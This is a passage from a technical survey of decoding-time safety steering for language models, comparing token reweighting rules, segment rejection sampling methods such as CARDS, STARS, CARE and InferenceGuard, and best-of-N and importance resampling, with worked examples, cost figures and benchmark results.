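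ARGS (2024) adds the score instead of multiplying by it. Einbinder and colleagues describe it as computing π + wV for each candidate, where w is a weight, and picking the candidate with the highest total instead of sampling. Rashid and colleagues give a version that uses log π in place of π, which picks the most likely token under the exp(λV) rule with λ = w. Rare tokens win much more easily in the first version. At w = 1, a token with a probability of 0.0001 beats one with a probability of 0.01 there if its V is 0.01 higher. In the logarithmic version, its V would have to be 4.6 higher, which is impossible because V never exceeds 1.

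| Method | Value computed for each candidate | Choice of token |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | π · V | Random draw |
| Reward-augmented decoding | π · exp(λR) | Random draw |
| Controlled decoding and VAS | π · exp(λV) | Random draw |
| ARGS | π + wV, or log π + wV | Highest value |

### The exact factor

The target distribution determines what the factor ought to be. With yes-or-no safety labels, a token's weight is V + (1 − V)·exp(−λ), as shown earlier. Multiplying it by exp(λ), which is the same for every token and so changes nothing, gives a more convenient form:

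exact factor = V·exp(λ) + (1 − V)

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, use the general version for any reward, which is the average of exp(λ × reward) over the base model's completions. (They write 1/η for λ.)

The exp(λV) rule averages before taking the exponential, which gives a different weight from averaging the exponentials. Suppose a token has V = 0.5 and λ = 3. Half of its completions are safe, with a weight of exp(3), or about 20.1, and the other half have a weight of 1, so the average weight is about 10.5. The exp(λV) rule gives exp(1.5), or about 4.5. The two formulas agree only when V is 0 or 1, and for any V in between, exp(λV) is too low.

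Suppose there are three candidate tokens: a risky one with a base probability of 0.5 and V = 0.1, an uncertain one with a base probability of 0.3 and V = 0.5, and a safe one with a base probability of 0.2 and V = 0.9. At λ = 3, the exact factors are 2.91, 10.54 and 18.18. Multiplying them by the base probabilities gives 1.45, 3.16 and 3.64, and dividing each product by their sum, 8.25, gives the new probabilities. The table shows the results for each rule at three strengths.

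| Rule | Risky (V = 0.1) | Uncertain (V = 0.5) | Safe (V = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| exp(λV), λ = 1 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Exact, λ = 1 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| exp(λV), λ = 3 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Exact, λ = 3 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| exp(λV), λ = 10 | under 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Exact, λ = 10 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| FUDGE | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

At λ = 1 the two rules give nearly the same probabilities. At λ = 3 the exp(λV) rule already moves too much probability to the safe token, mostly from the uncertain one. By λ = 10 it picks the safe token almost every time. The exact rule has by then converged to FUDGE's probabilities, because V·exp(λ) is much larger than 1 − V when λ is large, which leaves a factor proportional to V. The exact rule therefore provides the strength setting that FUDGE lacks, ranging from the base model at λ = 0 to FUDGE at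 very high λ.

The strictest exact rule still picks the risky token 13% of the time because one in ten completions after that token is safe, and the decoder will steer the later tokens towards those completions. If the decoder follows the exact rule at λ = 3 to the end of the response, the chance of a safe ending rises from the base model's 0.38 to 0.92. With FUDGE's rule and a perfect V, it rises to 1.

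ARGS does not choose the uncertain token at any weight w. In its plain version, it chooses the risky token when w is below 0.375 and the safe one when w is above that, so a small change in w near that value can switch the output.

### How the error adds up over a response

With the exact factors, the probability of each token is its base probability times its own factor, divided by the factor of the prefix before it. When these probabilities are multiplied over a whole response, every intermediate factor cancels because it appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. Only the first and last factors remain, so the product is the target probability. With exp(λV), the intermediate terms don't cancel, so two equally safe responses can get different multipliers.

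A two-token example shows the effect. The base model starts with A or B, each with probability 0.5. Every response that starts with A is safe. After B, the next token makes the response safe or unsafe with equal probability, so V is 0.5. At λ = 3 the results are as follows.

| Response | Base model | Target | exp(λV) at both tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, safe | 0.50 | 0.656 | 0.818 |
| B, safe | 0.25 | 0.328 | 0.174 |
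| B, unsafe | 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.009 |

In the base model, the safe A response is twice as common as the safe B response. The target keeps that ratio because both responses have the same energy. The exp(λV) rule raises the ratio to 4.7 because it penalizes B for a risk that steering the second token would mostly have removed.

The extra caution lowers the unsafe share from 1.6% to 0.9%. An exact rule with λ raised to about 3.6 also reaches 0.9%, but it stays closer to the base model, with a KL divergence of 0.25 compared with 0.31 for exp(λV).

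The exp(λV) rule gives the best balance between expected safety and KL divergence at a single token if the decoder adjusts only that token and the base model writes the rest unsteered. Mudgal and colleagues prove this and note that the token-level problem is more restrictive than the whole-response one. Han and colleagues incorrectly present the rule as the solution to the whole-response problem.

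Zhou and colleagues demonstrate the failure with a small decision tree. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the base model gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0, for an average of 0.05. As λ grows, the exp(λV) rule converges on the left branch and its reward of 0.1, while the exact rule converges on the right branch and the reward of 1. This reversal can't happen with yes-or-no outcomes, because the two rules then differ only in how strongly they favour tokens with a higher V.

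### The exact rule in practice

Zhou and colleagues compared the rules on mathematics problems rather than safety. The two-outcome formula still applies because an answer is either right or wrong, and V is the probability of a correct answer. They used a one-billion-parameter scorer to guide eight-billion-parameter base models on school word problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH).

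| Base model and test | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, exp(λV) | Accuracy, exact | KL, exp(λV) | KL, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The exact rule was slightly more accurate in every case and moved the model less than half as far from its original distribution. The accuracy gains are weak evidence for the formula because the full method also retrains its scorer on steered text, and a second round of retraining added about one point in validation tests. The difference in KL divergence is much larger and matches the theory's prediction. At its usual setting of λ = 10, the exact rule is nearly the same as FUDGE's. When Zhou and colleagues varied λ, high settings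 of the exp(λV) rule moved the model so far from its original distribution that its accuracy fell below the unsteered model's.

For a developer who already has a yes-or-no V, the exact factor uses the same input and takes no more computation, and the same scorer works at any λ. Graded energies are harder because the average of exp(−λE) depends on the full distribution of outcomes after a token, not just their mean. Zhou and colleagues' scorer can predict a histogram of rewards, which the decoder uses to compute the average for its chosen λ.

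Even the right formula helps little if V is inaccurate. Mudgal and colleagues tried token-by-token steering for helpfulness and harmlessness on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and saw little improvement over their baselines. When they used their prefix scorers to pick the better of two finished responses, the choices matched human preferences on 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train the scorers and 50% for guessing. Token-by-token steering worked well for a cleaner objective, making responses longer. Noise in the scorer is a likely reason for the difference, because one token usually changes the chance of a good ending only slightly, and a small error in V can hide that change.

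Han and colleagues found the same dependence when they trained VAS scorers on datasets of different sizes. Going from 32,000 to 96,000 examples cut the error in predicted rewards from 0.85 to 0.68 and raised the steered model's average reward from 0.29 to 0.41. In their summarisation tests, GPT-4 rated VAS's summaries better than the unsteered model's 75% of the time and better than FUDGE's 60% of the time. They had trained FUDGE's classifier on human-labelled summaries and the VAS scorer on the base model's own summaries, so the comparison with FUDGE gives little evidence about whether multiplying by V or by exp(λV) works better.

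Deng and Raffel ran the most direct safety test of this early group. They gave GPT-2 Large prompts from a standard toxicity benchmark, drew 25 short continuations for each and recorded the toxicity score of the most toxic one. Reward-augmented decoding had the lowest average score of the methods they compared. Increasing λ lowered toxicity further but made the text less fluent. These 2023 results cover continuations of at most 20 tokens from a model that was already old.

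### Cost per token

An ordinary scorer takes ten calls per response token to score ten candidates. Rashid and colleagues counted the calls for summaries of Reddit posts, using a base model and scorers built from the same one-billion-parameter Llama.

| Method | Base-model calls per summary | Scorer calls per summary | Time for 100 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | not stated | 0 | 2 minutes |
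| ARGS | 60 | 597 | 32 minutes |
| Controlled decoding | 60 | 603 | 29 minutes |
| Scorer with one output per vocabulary token | 53 | 53 | 5 minutes |

The one-call scorer saves most of the added time, but its scores can be less accurate. When Zhou and colleagues tried both designs, the one-call scorer was about one percentage point worse on each of their two mathematics tests. Han and colleagues had difficulty training one because there are so many possible tokens.

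If the scorer runs separately on each candidate, the added computation depends largely on the scorer's size relative to the base model. Han and colleagues estimate that steering multiplies computation by roughly 1 + k·n/m, where k is the number of candidates and n and m are the computation per token of the scorer and the base model. With 20 candidates, a scorer as large as the base model multiplies the computation per token by 21, while a one-billion-parameter scorer adds about 29% to that of a 70-billion-parameter model. Deng and Raffel calculated that the same small scorer multiplied the computation for GPT-2 Large by 3.4 but added only 3% for a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA.

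These figures apply only if the scorer doesn't reprocess the prefix for every candidate. In a left-to-right model, adding a token doesn't change the results computed for earlier tokens, so the decoder can store and reuse them. For a 100-token response with 20 candidates per step, this cuts the scorer's work from 101,000 tokens to 2,000, not counting the prompt. But storing the results takes memory, and Deng and Raffel note that copying them for each candidate slows generation.

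A shorter candidate list saves time in proportion to the scorer's share of the work. In *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding*, a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, Coroi (2026) measured the speed of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 steered by a toxicity classifier. The model produced about 31 tokens per second unsteered, 21–29 with five candidates, 13–15 with 20 and 7–10 with 50. Toxicity fell by broadly similar amounts for all three list sizes, because the less likely candidates rarely changed the outcome. A short list is riskier on a prompt where most of the likely continuations are harmful, since it may contain no safe token.

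Even a probe on the base model's hidden states adds some computation, because the base model has to process each candidate token to produce its hidden state. Scoring 20 candidates means running the base model on a batch of 20 single tokens, although the decoder can reuse the result for the token it chooses. A probe with one output per vocabulary token could avoid this step by scoring every candidate from the current hidden state.

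A separate scorer can work even with a base model that is available only through an online service, if the service reports token probabilities. Han and colleagues steered GPT-3.5 using only its five most likely next tokens and a one-billion-parameter scorer. When the prompt included one worked example, the scorer raised the success rate at writing commands for a home-search tool from 62.8% to 84.5%.

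### Separate weights for different violations

When the energy is a weighted sum over several kinds of violation, with one score v_c and one weight w_c per category, the factor becomes exp(−λ Σ w_c·v_c). The operator can change the weights between requests without retraining anything. Han and colleagues used this approach to improve three qualities of a summary together, with a separately trained scorer for each. Mudgal and colleagues used it to correct a side effect. Steering for helpfulness and harmlessness had made responses longer, so they added a penalty on length. This kept the length near the original, but a judge then preferred the steered responses less often. (In that test they chose between blocks of text, not single tokens.)

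FUDGE combines rules by multiplying their V scores, which is correct only if the violations are independent given the prefix. Suppose that, after some token, half of the completions contain a threat and the same half contain an insult. Each V is 0.5, so their product is 0.25, but the true chance of a response with neither is 0.5. The decoder would penalise the token twice for the same completions. To avoid this, a developer can train one more scorer to predict whether a response will be free of all violations. If the categories also need different weights, the exact factor requires the probability of every combination of violations, and six yes-or-no categories have 64 combinations.

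Coroi tested category weights that differed from user to user. The classifier scored each candidate for toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats. The weights came from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. A category got a high weight if the responses a user disliked tended to score high on it. For each candidate, the decoder multiplied the weighted sum of the scores by a strength of 30,000 and subtracted the result from the log-probability. It then chose the candidate with the highest value. The strength is large because the scores and weights were tiny. With a weight of 0.03 and a score of 0.001, the penalty is 0.9, which cuts a token's relative probability by about 60%.

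A second classifier compared each steered response with one that the same user had accepted. The average difference between their toxicity scores fell by 21%, from 0.0107 to 0.0085 on a scale from 0 to 1. Coroi also checked whether the weights steered in the right direction by measuring how closely the reductions across the six categories matched each user's weights. The median match was 0.845, where 1 is perfect, but it was still 0.765 when Coroi paired the reductions with other users' weights, so most of the match did not depend on the individual user. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0097), so the thesis is modest evidence that category weights work as intended.

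Two of Coroi's examples show how such weights can change an answer. Asked why a US politician had been censored, the unsteered model quoted a slur in full, while the steered model replaced most of the word with a blank and kept the facts. In the second example, a user with a high weight on identity attacks asked whether Islam is a peaceful religion. The unsteered answer discussed conquests and groups that justify terrorism with religious teachings, while the steered one emphasised compassion and tolerance. The identity-attack score fell from 0.28 to 0.06, but the steered answer also left out history that the user may have wanted.

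Besides testing a single model and using no human judges, the thesis has two other limits. People rated the PRISM responses mainly for helpfulness, so a user's weights partly reflect which toxic responses that user happened to see. The classifier also scored the text written so far instead of predicting how the response would end, so it could penalise an insult only as the insult appeared.

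## Redrawing segments that score badly

Reweighting changes the probability of each token before the decoder draws it. A decoder can reach the same target distribution by letting the base model write normally and discarding some of the results. This procedure, called rejection sampling, has three steps:

1. Draw a response y from the base model.
2. Compute its energy and accept the response with probability exp(−λE(y)).
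3. Otherwise discard it and draw again.

The energy must never be negative, or the acceptance probability could exceed 1. Both v and −log(1 − v) meet this condition.

In each round, the chance of drawing a particular response y and then accepting it is π(y|x)·exp(−λE(y)). The chance of accepting any response in that round is the sum of these products over all responses, which is Z(x). Dividing the first probability by the second gives the probability of y among accepted responses. This is exactly the target distribution, so the decoder can sample from it without computing Z(x).

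With the three replies from the opening section and λ = 3, the decoder accepts the insulting reply with probability 0.07, the curt one with probability 0.55 and the courteous one with probability 0.86. Weighting these probabilities by how often the base model writes each reply gives an overall acceptance rate of 0.291, so the decoder needs 1/0.291, or about 3.4, draws on average to accept one. With stronger steering, at λ = 10, the acceptance rate falls to 0.10 and the average rises to 9.9 draws. The number of draws also depends on the prompt. If nearly every response has an energy close to zero, the first draw usually passes, but if the rule is a hard cut-off and only one response in 100 meets it, the decoder needs 100 draws on average.

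### How much text to redraw at once

Redrawing whole responses wastes computation, because the base model finishes every response before the classifier rejects it. Suppose a response has four sentences, and each breaks the rule with probability 0.5, independently of the others. One response in 16 will have no violations, so redrawing whole responses takes 64 sentences on average. Checking each sentence as it appears, and redrawing it if it fails, takes an average of two draws per sentence, or eight sentences. In this example, the accepted text has the same distribution under both methods.

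At the other extreme, a decoder can redraw single tokens. Einbinder and colleagues draw up to K candidates for the next token and accept the first one whose prefix safety score V reaches a threshold c. The accepted token is an exact sample from the base model's distribution restricted to tokens that pass. *Token-level Accept or Reject* (2025) trains a small model to accept or reject each candidate from the base model's last hidden state, and removes each rejected token from the candidate list before trying another. Both methods need at least one scorer call per token, so they work best with a small scorer.

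Segments of a few words to a few dozen are a compromise between scoring every token and scoring only the whole response. The scorer runs once per candidate segment, and a rejection wastes only that segment. But the scorer must score unfinished text, which classifiers trained on finished responses do poorly.

### How CARDS works

In *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) try to avoid this difficulty by choosing where each segment ends. Their method, CARDS, uses an ordinary reward model trained on complete responses and scores text only where a unit of meaning seems complete.

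To find these places, the decoder computes the entropy of the base model's next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are plausible. Entropy tends to be low in the middle of a phrase and higher at the start of a new one. When it reaches a threshold (3.0 for Llama 7B, 2.0 for Mistral 7B), the decoder ends the segment just before the uncertain token. A length limit, such as 32 tokens, keeps segments from getting too long. Li and colleagues recommend a threshold that divides each response into five to ten segments.

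The reward model then scores the prompt, the text accepted so far and the new segment together. If the reward is r and the required score is τ, the decoder accepts the segment with probability

exp(λ(r − τ)), or 1 if r is above τ

The reward is a negative energy. Li and colleagues set β, which is 1/λ, to 0.7, so λ is about 1.4. A segment that falls one point short of the required score passes 24% of the time, and one two points short passes 6%. After a rejection, the base model writes another segment from the same prefix.

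The required score rises steadily with the length of the text, because longer prefixes tend to get higher rewards. It starts halfway between the prompt's own reward and a final goal. For example, if the prompt scores 4.5 and the goal is 8.5, it starts at 6.5, reaches 7.5 halfway to the length limit and ends at 8.5.

The random element in the test saves time. When Li and colleagues accepted only segments that met the required score, 100 responses from Llama 7B took 106 minutes and the average reward was 9.01. With the random element, the responses took 66 minutes and the average reward was 8.71. With a much weaker test, at λ = 0.5, the average reward fell to 3.5, below the 5.8 they report for the unsteered model. This is odd because accepting more segments should only bring the output closer to unsteered text.

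### Does scoring segments work?

Li and colleagues checked their segmentation on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between pairs of chatbot responses. They measured how often the reward model scored the preferred response higher when given only part of each. With entropy-based segments, accuracy came closest to that on full responses and was higher than with two alternative ways of scoring fixed-length segments. Entropy-based segments also gave a stronger correlation between the rewards of partial and full responses, though some correlation is inevitable because the full response contains the partial one.

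Ending a segment at every full stop is simpler than the entropy rule and works at least as well for quality. With Mistral 7B, it gave an average reward of 13.44, compared with 12.17 for the entropy rule, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 both rated its responses slightly higher. But it took 880 base-model calls per response instead of 568, probably because sentences are longer than entropy-based segments, so each rejection discards more text. The benefit seems to come from scoring complete units of text, and the entropy rule mainly makes those units shorter.

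The table shows how much compute decoding takes for Llama 7B with responses of up to 128 tokens. The reward model is about the same size as the base model.

| Method | Base-model calls per response | Reward-model calls per response | Minutes per 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawing whole responses | 2,554 | 20 | 224 |
| Scoring every candidate token (ARGS) | 128 | 5,120 | 239 |
| TreeBoN (tree search over segments) | 856 | 45 | 96 |
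| CARDS | 833 | 39 | 76 |

CARDS takes 66% less time than redrawing whole responses with Llama 7B and 73% less with Mistral 7B. The paper's figure of about 70% comes from these two results. CARDS also takes 21–24% less time than TreeBoN, the other segment method. It still needs about six times as many base-model calls as decoding without steering for Llama 7B, and four times as many for Mistral 7B.

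Redrawing segments is also awkward to run on several prompts at once, because their segments end at different points. When Li and colleagues processed four prompts together and ended all four segments at the same time, based on their average entropy, Mistral's reward fell from 12.17 to 9.74 and base-model calls rose from 568 to 927.

### The safety results

The safety gains were small. Li and colleagues gave both models 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 200 from SafeRLHF, two standard test sets, and GPT-4o judged whether each response complied.

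| Base model | Test set | Harmful compliance, unsteered | With CARDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | AdvBench | 100% | 93% |
| Llama 7B | SafeRLHF | 96% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B | AdvBench | 71% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | SafeRLHF | 85% | 82% |

On the ordinary HH-RLHF prompts, GPT-4 rated the steered Llama responses at least as good as the unsteered ones 99% of the time, and Claude 3 did so 96% of the time. Results on the two kinds of test probably differ for two reasons. First, the reward model measures general quality, including helpfulness, so a detailed answer to a harmful request may score well. Second, rejection sampling can only choose among texts that the base model writes, and Llama 7B almost never refused.

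Some of the gain in reward also depends on which reward model scores the responses. CARDS raised Mistral's average reward from 5.05 to 12.49 when scored by the reward model that steered it, but only from 6.05 to 6.14 when scored by the one made for Llama. Llama's responses improved more clearly when scored by Mistral's reward model, from 1.58 to 3.89.

### Where CARDS gives up exact sampling

The proof at the start of this section covers complete responses and the exact acceptance probability. CARDS departs from it in several ways.

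Rewards have no upper limit, so an exact sampler would have to set τ to the highest reward that any response could get, and it would reject almost every draw. CARDS uses a lower τ and accepts everything above it, so it treats good and excellent segments alike. In the example with three replies, suppose the decoder accepts every reply with a violation score of 0.2 or less, and accepts the insult with probability exp(−3 × 0.7), or 0.12. It then needs 2.1 draws on average instead of 3.4. The final probabilities are 0.16 for the insulting reply, 0.63 for the curt one and 0.21 for the courteous one, compared with 0.14, 0.57 and 0.30 in the target. For safety, this trade-off may be acceptable, since the curt and courteous replies keep the three-to-one ratio they had in the base model.

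CARDS also uses the reward of a partial response in place of the average reward of its possible endings. Even with the exact average, its rule would have the same error as the exp(λV) rule, and this error builds up over segments as it does over tokens. The required score also rises with length, so it is higher for a long candidate than for a short one drawn from the same prefix.

### STARS: fixed blocks and a retry limit

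In *STARS*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) keep the acceptance rule and rising requirement of CARDS but cut the text into blocks of 32 tokens. They argue that finding segments by entropy adds computation, but the base model already produces the probabilities needed for it. Fixed blocks can also end in the middle of a sentence, where ordinary reward models are less reliable.

As in CARDS, only the random draw changes on a retry. But STARS adds a limit of 20 candidates per block, after which the decoder accepts the current one whatever its score.

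Quamar and colleagues tested six models with seven or eight billion parameters each on 300 prompts per dataset, and used GPT-4.1 to choose the less harmful of two responses. STARS beat the unsteered model in 63–73% of comparisons on HH-RLHF and 53–76% on HarmfulQA, a set of harmful questions. Best-of-10, which draws ten complete responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, did about as well with a similar amount of computation, and each method had the higher win rate in six of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

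The judge could not declare a tie and had to ignore everything except harmlessness, so these win rates do not measure the overall quality of the answers. In one example, a user asked how to pick locks and steal from homes. The unsteered model began to help. With STARS, the model refused, but its response also included the claim that every known way of picking a lock leaves evidence of tampering, and was inconsistent about whether the answer to the question was yes or no.

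### CARE: changing the prompt before the retry

A prefix may already lead into a harmful answer, in which case redrawing from the same prefix helps little. For example, most continuations of "Here are the steps for making the device: first," will be harmful. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) goes back to an earlier point and also changes the model's input before generating again.

CARE holds back the most recent tokens from the user (40 in the main test). After every 20 new tokens, a guard model checks the whole response so far. If the guard model flags it, the decoder deletes the held-back tokens. It then shows the base model the deleted answer and prompts it to write a brief self-criticism that starts with an apology. This criticism replaces the deleted text, and the response continues from there. The user sees the answer break off, followed by an apology and a change of direction.

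Hu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on prompts from the BeaverTails safety dataset, allowing up to five attempts per intervention. GPT-4o compared each Qwen response with a response GPT-4o had written, and the quality score is the share of comparisons that Qwen won.

| What happens after the rollback | Harmful responses | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary redraw | 10.1% | 58.3% |
| Apology phrase only | 6.1% | 55.2% |
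| Self-criticism, no fixed opening | 5.8% | 54.7% |
| Self-criticism that opens with the apology | 4.5% | 56.0% |

The unsteered model gave harmful responses 12.3% of the time. Ordinary redrawing removed less than a fifth of them, while self-criticism removed almost two-thirds. Self-criticism does this by sampling from a distribution other than the target, because the base model writes the new text in response to a different prompt.

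Redrawing from further back reduced harmful output more than retrying more often. With a buffer of 20 hidden tokens, extra retries did not lower the harmful share below around 4.5%. A larger buffer with a single retry reduced it to about 1%, but made the user wait longer.

Rollback also limits the loss of quality from crude steering methods such as contrastive decoding, which subtracts an uncensored model's token scores from the base model's. Contrastive decoding reduced harmful responses to 6.6% when applied to every token at full strength, but it brought the quality score close to zero. When Hu and colleagues used it only after the guard model raised an alarm, 4.6% of responses were harmful and the quality score was 49.6%.

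A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 classifier from the HarmBench project served as the guard and also measured the share of final outputs that were harmful. Harmful text that it missed during generation would therefore usually count as safe in the results.

### InferenceGuard: a running safety budget

The methods above test each piece of text against a required score. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, instead give the whole response a safety budget, set at 10 in their tests. A cost model scores the text as it grows, and the decoder subtracts each cost from what remains:

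remaining budget = previous budget − cost of the new text

The paper also gives later violations very slightly less weight. Several mild violations can together use up the budget, even if none would fail a test on its own. A response that uses up the budget gets a very large penalty.

The decoder, InferenceGuard, searches for a good response within the budget. It extends many partial responses in parallel (128 in the main test), 32 tokens at a time, and keeps the best quarter. A reward model or a trained critic ranks those still within budget. The critic has about 0.7 billion parameters, takes the base model's internal state as input, and predicts both the final reward and whether the response will stay within budget.

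The decoder retries only if every continuation in a batch fails. It then bars each token in the failed batch from reappearing at the same position, which forces the base model to write something different. This also rules out harmless words that occurred there, which could make the wording unnatural. After two rounds, the decoder keeps the highest-scoring continuations from the last batch, even if all of them are over budget.

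Ji and colleagues tested the method on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, using Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which has.

| Method | Alpaca: within budget | Alpaca: seconds per response | Beaver: within budget | Beaver: seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 29.5% | 1.1 | 75.9% | 1.2 |
| Search with the budget, no retries | 58.9% | 39 | 97.4% | 39 |
| InferenceGuard | 88.1% | 65 | 99.7% | 39 |
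| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 71 | 100% | 39 |

On Alpaca, barring the failed tokens raised the share within budget from 59% to 88%. On Beaver, the search alone nearly always succeeded, so barring tokens could add little. In both cases, the computation took 30 to 65 times as long as the unsteered model.

### What "almost surely" safe assumes

Ji and colleagues prove that an ideal decoder stays within the budget almost surely, meaning with probability 1. They assume that going over budget has an infinite cost and that the best possible decoder has a finite expected cost. If that decoder had any positive probability of going over budget, its expected cost would be infinite, so that probability must be 0.

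The theorem therefore assumes that a decoder with finite expected cost exists, and it applies to the optimal decoder. InferenceGuard approximates that decoder with a limited search, which can fail. On Alpaca, 9% of responses went over budget even in the best configuration. The practical version also replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one. A tiny risk of a violation can then be worth taking if it brings enough extra reward, so Ji and colleagues need a further argument about what happens as the penalty approaches infinity.

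The theory also assumes that costs are never negative, so that safe text cannot increase the remaining budget. But the cost model in the experiments produces negative values, with an average of −2.94 for Beaver under InferenceGuard with the critic. The assumption holds only if the software sets these to zero before subtracting them.

In the theorem, "safe" means within the budget according to the cost model. The same cost model guided the search and measured the results, so the 100% for Beaver means that no response scored over budget. A harmful response with a low score would satisfy the theorem and count as a success in the table.

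### When every retry fails

The four methods differ most in how they handle repeated failure.

| Method | What triggers a retry | What changes | What happens when retries run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARDS | A segment fails a random test based on its reward | Only the random draw | No stated limit |
| STARS | A 32-token block fails the same kind of test | Only the random draw | Accepts the current block after 20 candidates |
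| CARE | A guard model flags the response so far | The model writes a self-criticism and continues from it | Continues generating after a set number of attempts |
| InferenceGuard | Every continuation in a batch is over budget | Tokens from failed continuations are barred | Keeps the highest-scoring continuations from the last round |

Without a limit on redraws, a decoder can stall. At the CARDS setting of λ ≈ 1.4, a segment five points short of the required score passes about once in 1,265 tries. If the base model produces nothing better from a given prefix, the user waits until one of these segments passes and still gets a bad segment.

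When the number of draws is limited, what the decoder returns after the last failure can matter as much as the test. In the earlier example with three possible replies and λ = 3, a decoder allowed three draws fails on all of them 36% of the time. If it then keeps the last reply, as STARS does with a block, users receive the insult 37% of the time, compared with 14% under unlimited rejection sampling. Rejected replies are mostly insults, so accepting one by default brings back many of those the test removed. Keeping the draw with the lowest violation score reduces the insult rate to 26% and requires no extra classifier calls. Einbinder and colleagues use this kind of fallback for single tokens, choosing the candidate with the highest V. Refusing after three failures lowers the insult rate to 9%, but 36% of users get a refusal.

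When acceptable text is common, raising the limit on draws makes the choice of fallback less important. In this example, 20 draws all fail only 0.1% of the time. But on a prompt where just 1% of draws pass, 20 draws all fail 82% of the time, and the fallback determines most of what users see. Hu and colleagues suggest adding a refusal to CARE in future. Their results with larger buffers are a reason to go back further before refusing, since an earlier prefix may still have safe continuations.

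## Resampling and revising whole responses

Rejection sampling takes an unpredictable number of drafts. A decoder can instead draw a fixed number of complete responses, score them all and choose one, or it can revise a single response. Both approaches can use an ordinary classifier for finished text to do the scoring, but the user sees nothing until the procedure ends.

### Best-of-N and importance resampling

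Best-of-N draws N responses from the base model and returns the one with the lowest energy. Only the ranking matters, so the method has no λ, and N sets the steering strength instead. With N = 1, the method is the same as sampling from the base model. As N grows, the output approaches the lowest-energy response that the base model can write. The KL divergence from the base model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.2 nats for 8 responses and 3.2 nats for 64.

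Importance resampling starts with the same N drafts but draws one at random, with probability proportional to exp(−λE). The weight doesn't include π because the drafts come from the base model, so more likely responses appear more often. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) describes a recent version called soft best-of-N.

The table applies both methods to the three replies from the opening section, with λ = 3 and E = v.

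| Method | Insulting | Curt | Courteous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Target distribution | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Best of 4 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Importance resampling, 4 drafts | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Best of 64 | under 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Importance resampling, 64 drafts | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.29 |

With four drafts, best-of-N happens to land near the target, while importance resampling returns too many insults. With 64 drafts, importance resampling is almost exact, while best-of-N almost always returns the courteous reply. For safety, it is often more sensible to combine the two by discarding every draft that scores above a cut-off and picking at random among the rest. This is importance resampling with the infinite-penalty energy, and it preserves the variety of the acceptable replies.

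Neither method can return a response that isn't among the drafts. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, give the chance that N drafts include at least one good response as 1 − (1 − σ)^N, where σ is the base model's probability of writing one. If σ is 0.01, 64 drafts have a 47% chance of including a good response, and a 95% chance requires 299 drafts.

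More drafts also stop helping if the score picks the wrong ones. On the harmful requests in AdvBench, a one-billion-parameter Llama gave harmful responses 66% of the time. A reward model chose among the drafts, and a separate classifier judged them. Best-of-8 reduced the harmful share to 49% and best-of-32 to 44%. Going from 32 to 64 drafts raised the average reward further but did not reduce the harmful share. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) addresses this by adding a calibrated safety penalty to the score.

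### Early uses of importance resampling

In 2020, Bakhtin and colleagues used importance resampling to generate text using a classifier that distinguishes human from machine writing. Some of their classifiers process a passage in both directions, so they suit finished text but are awkward for steering token by token. The researchers avoided this problem by sampling complete continuations and weighting them by exp(−E).

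Ji, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization*, used the same sampler in their method, DAEMON. They wanted generated text to match human text on average in repetition, coherence, diversity and information content. The distribution that does this while staying closest to the base model again has the form π·exp(−E)/Z, where E is now a weighted sum of the metrics. They fitted the weights once, on a small development set, instead of choosing them by hand. A safety designer could similarly set a target for the average violation score and solve for λ, but DAEMON's tests covered only text quality, on Wikipedia and news articles.

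With N drafts, the sampler's relative error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so the sampler is exact only with infinitely many drafts. DAEMON draws its drafts at a lower temperature to get better candidates from a limited number. The weights don't correct for this, so the method tilts a sharper distribution than the original model's.

### Resampling drafts as they grow

Strong steering can require far too many drafts. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) notes that the number needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the distribution that supplies the drafts. As a rough guide, a divergence of 3 nats requires about 20 drafts, and 9 nats requires about 8,000. Importance resampling also applies its correction only after the base model has finished all the drafts, including many that were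 going badly from the first sentence.

Sequential Monte Carlo applies the correction along the way. It writes N drafts in parallel and repeats three steps:

1. Extend every draft by a token or a short segment.
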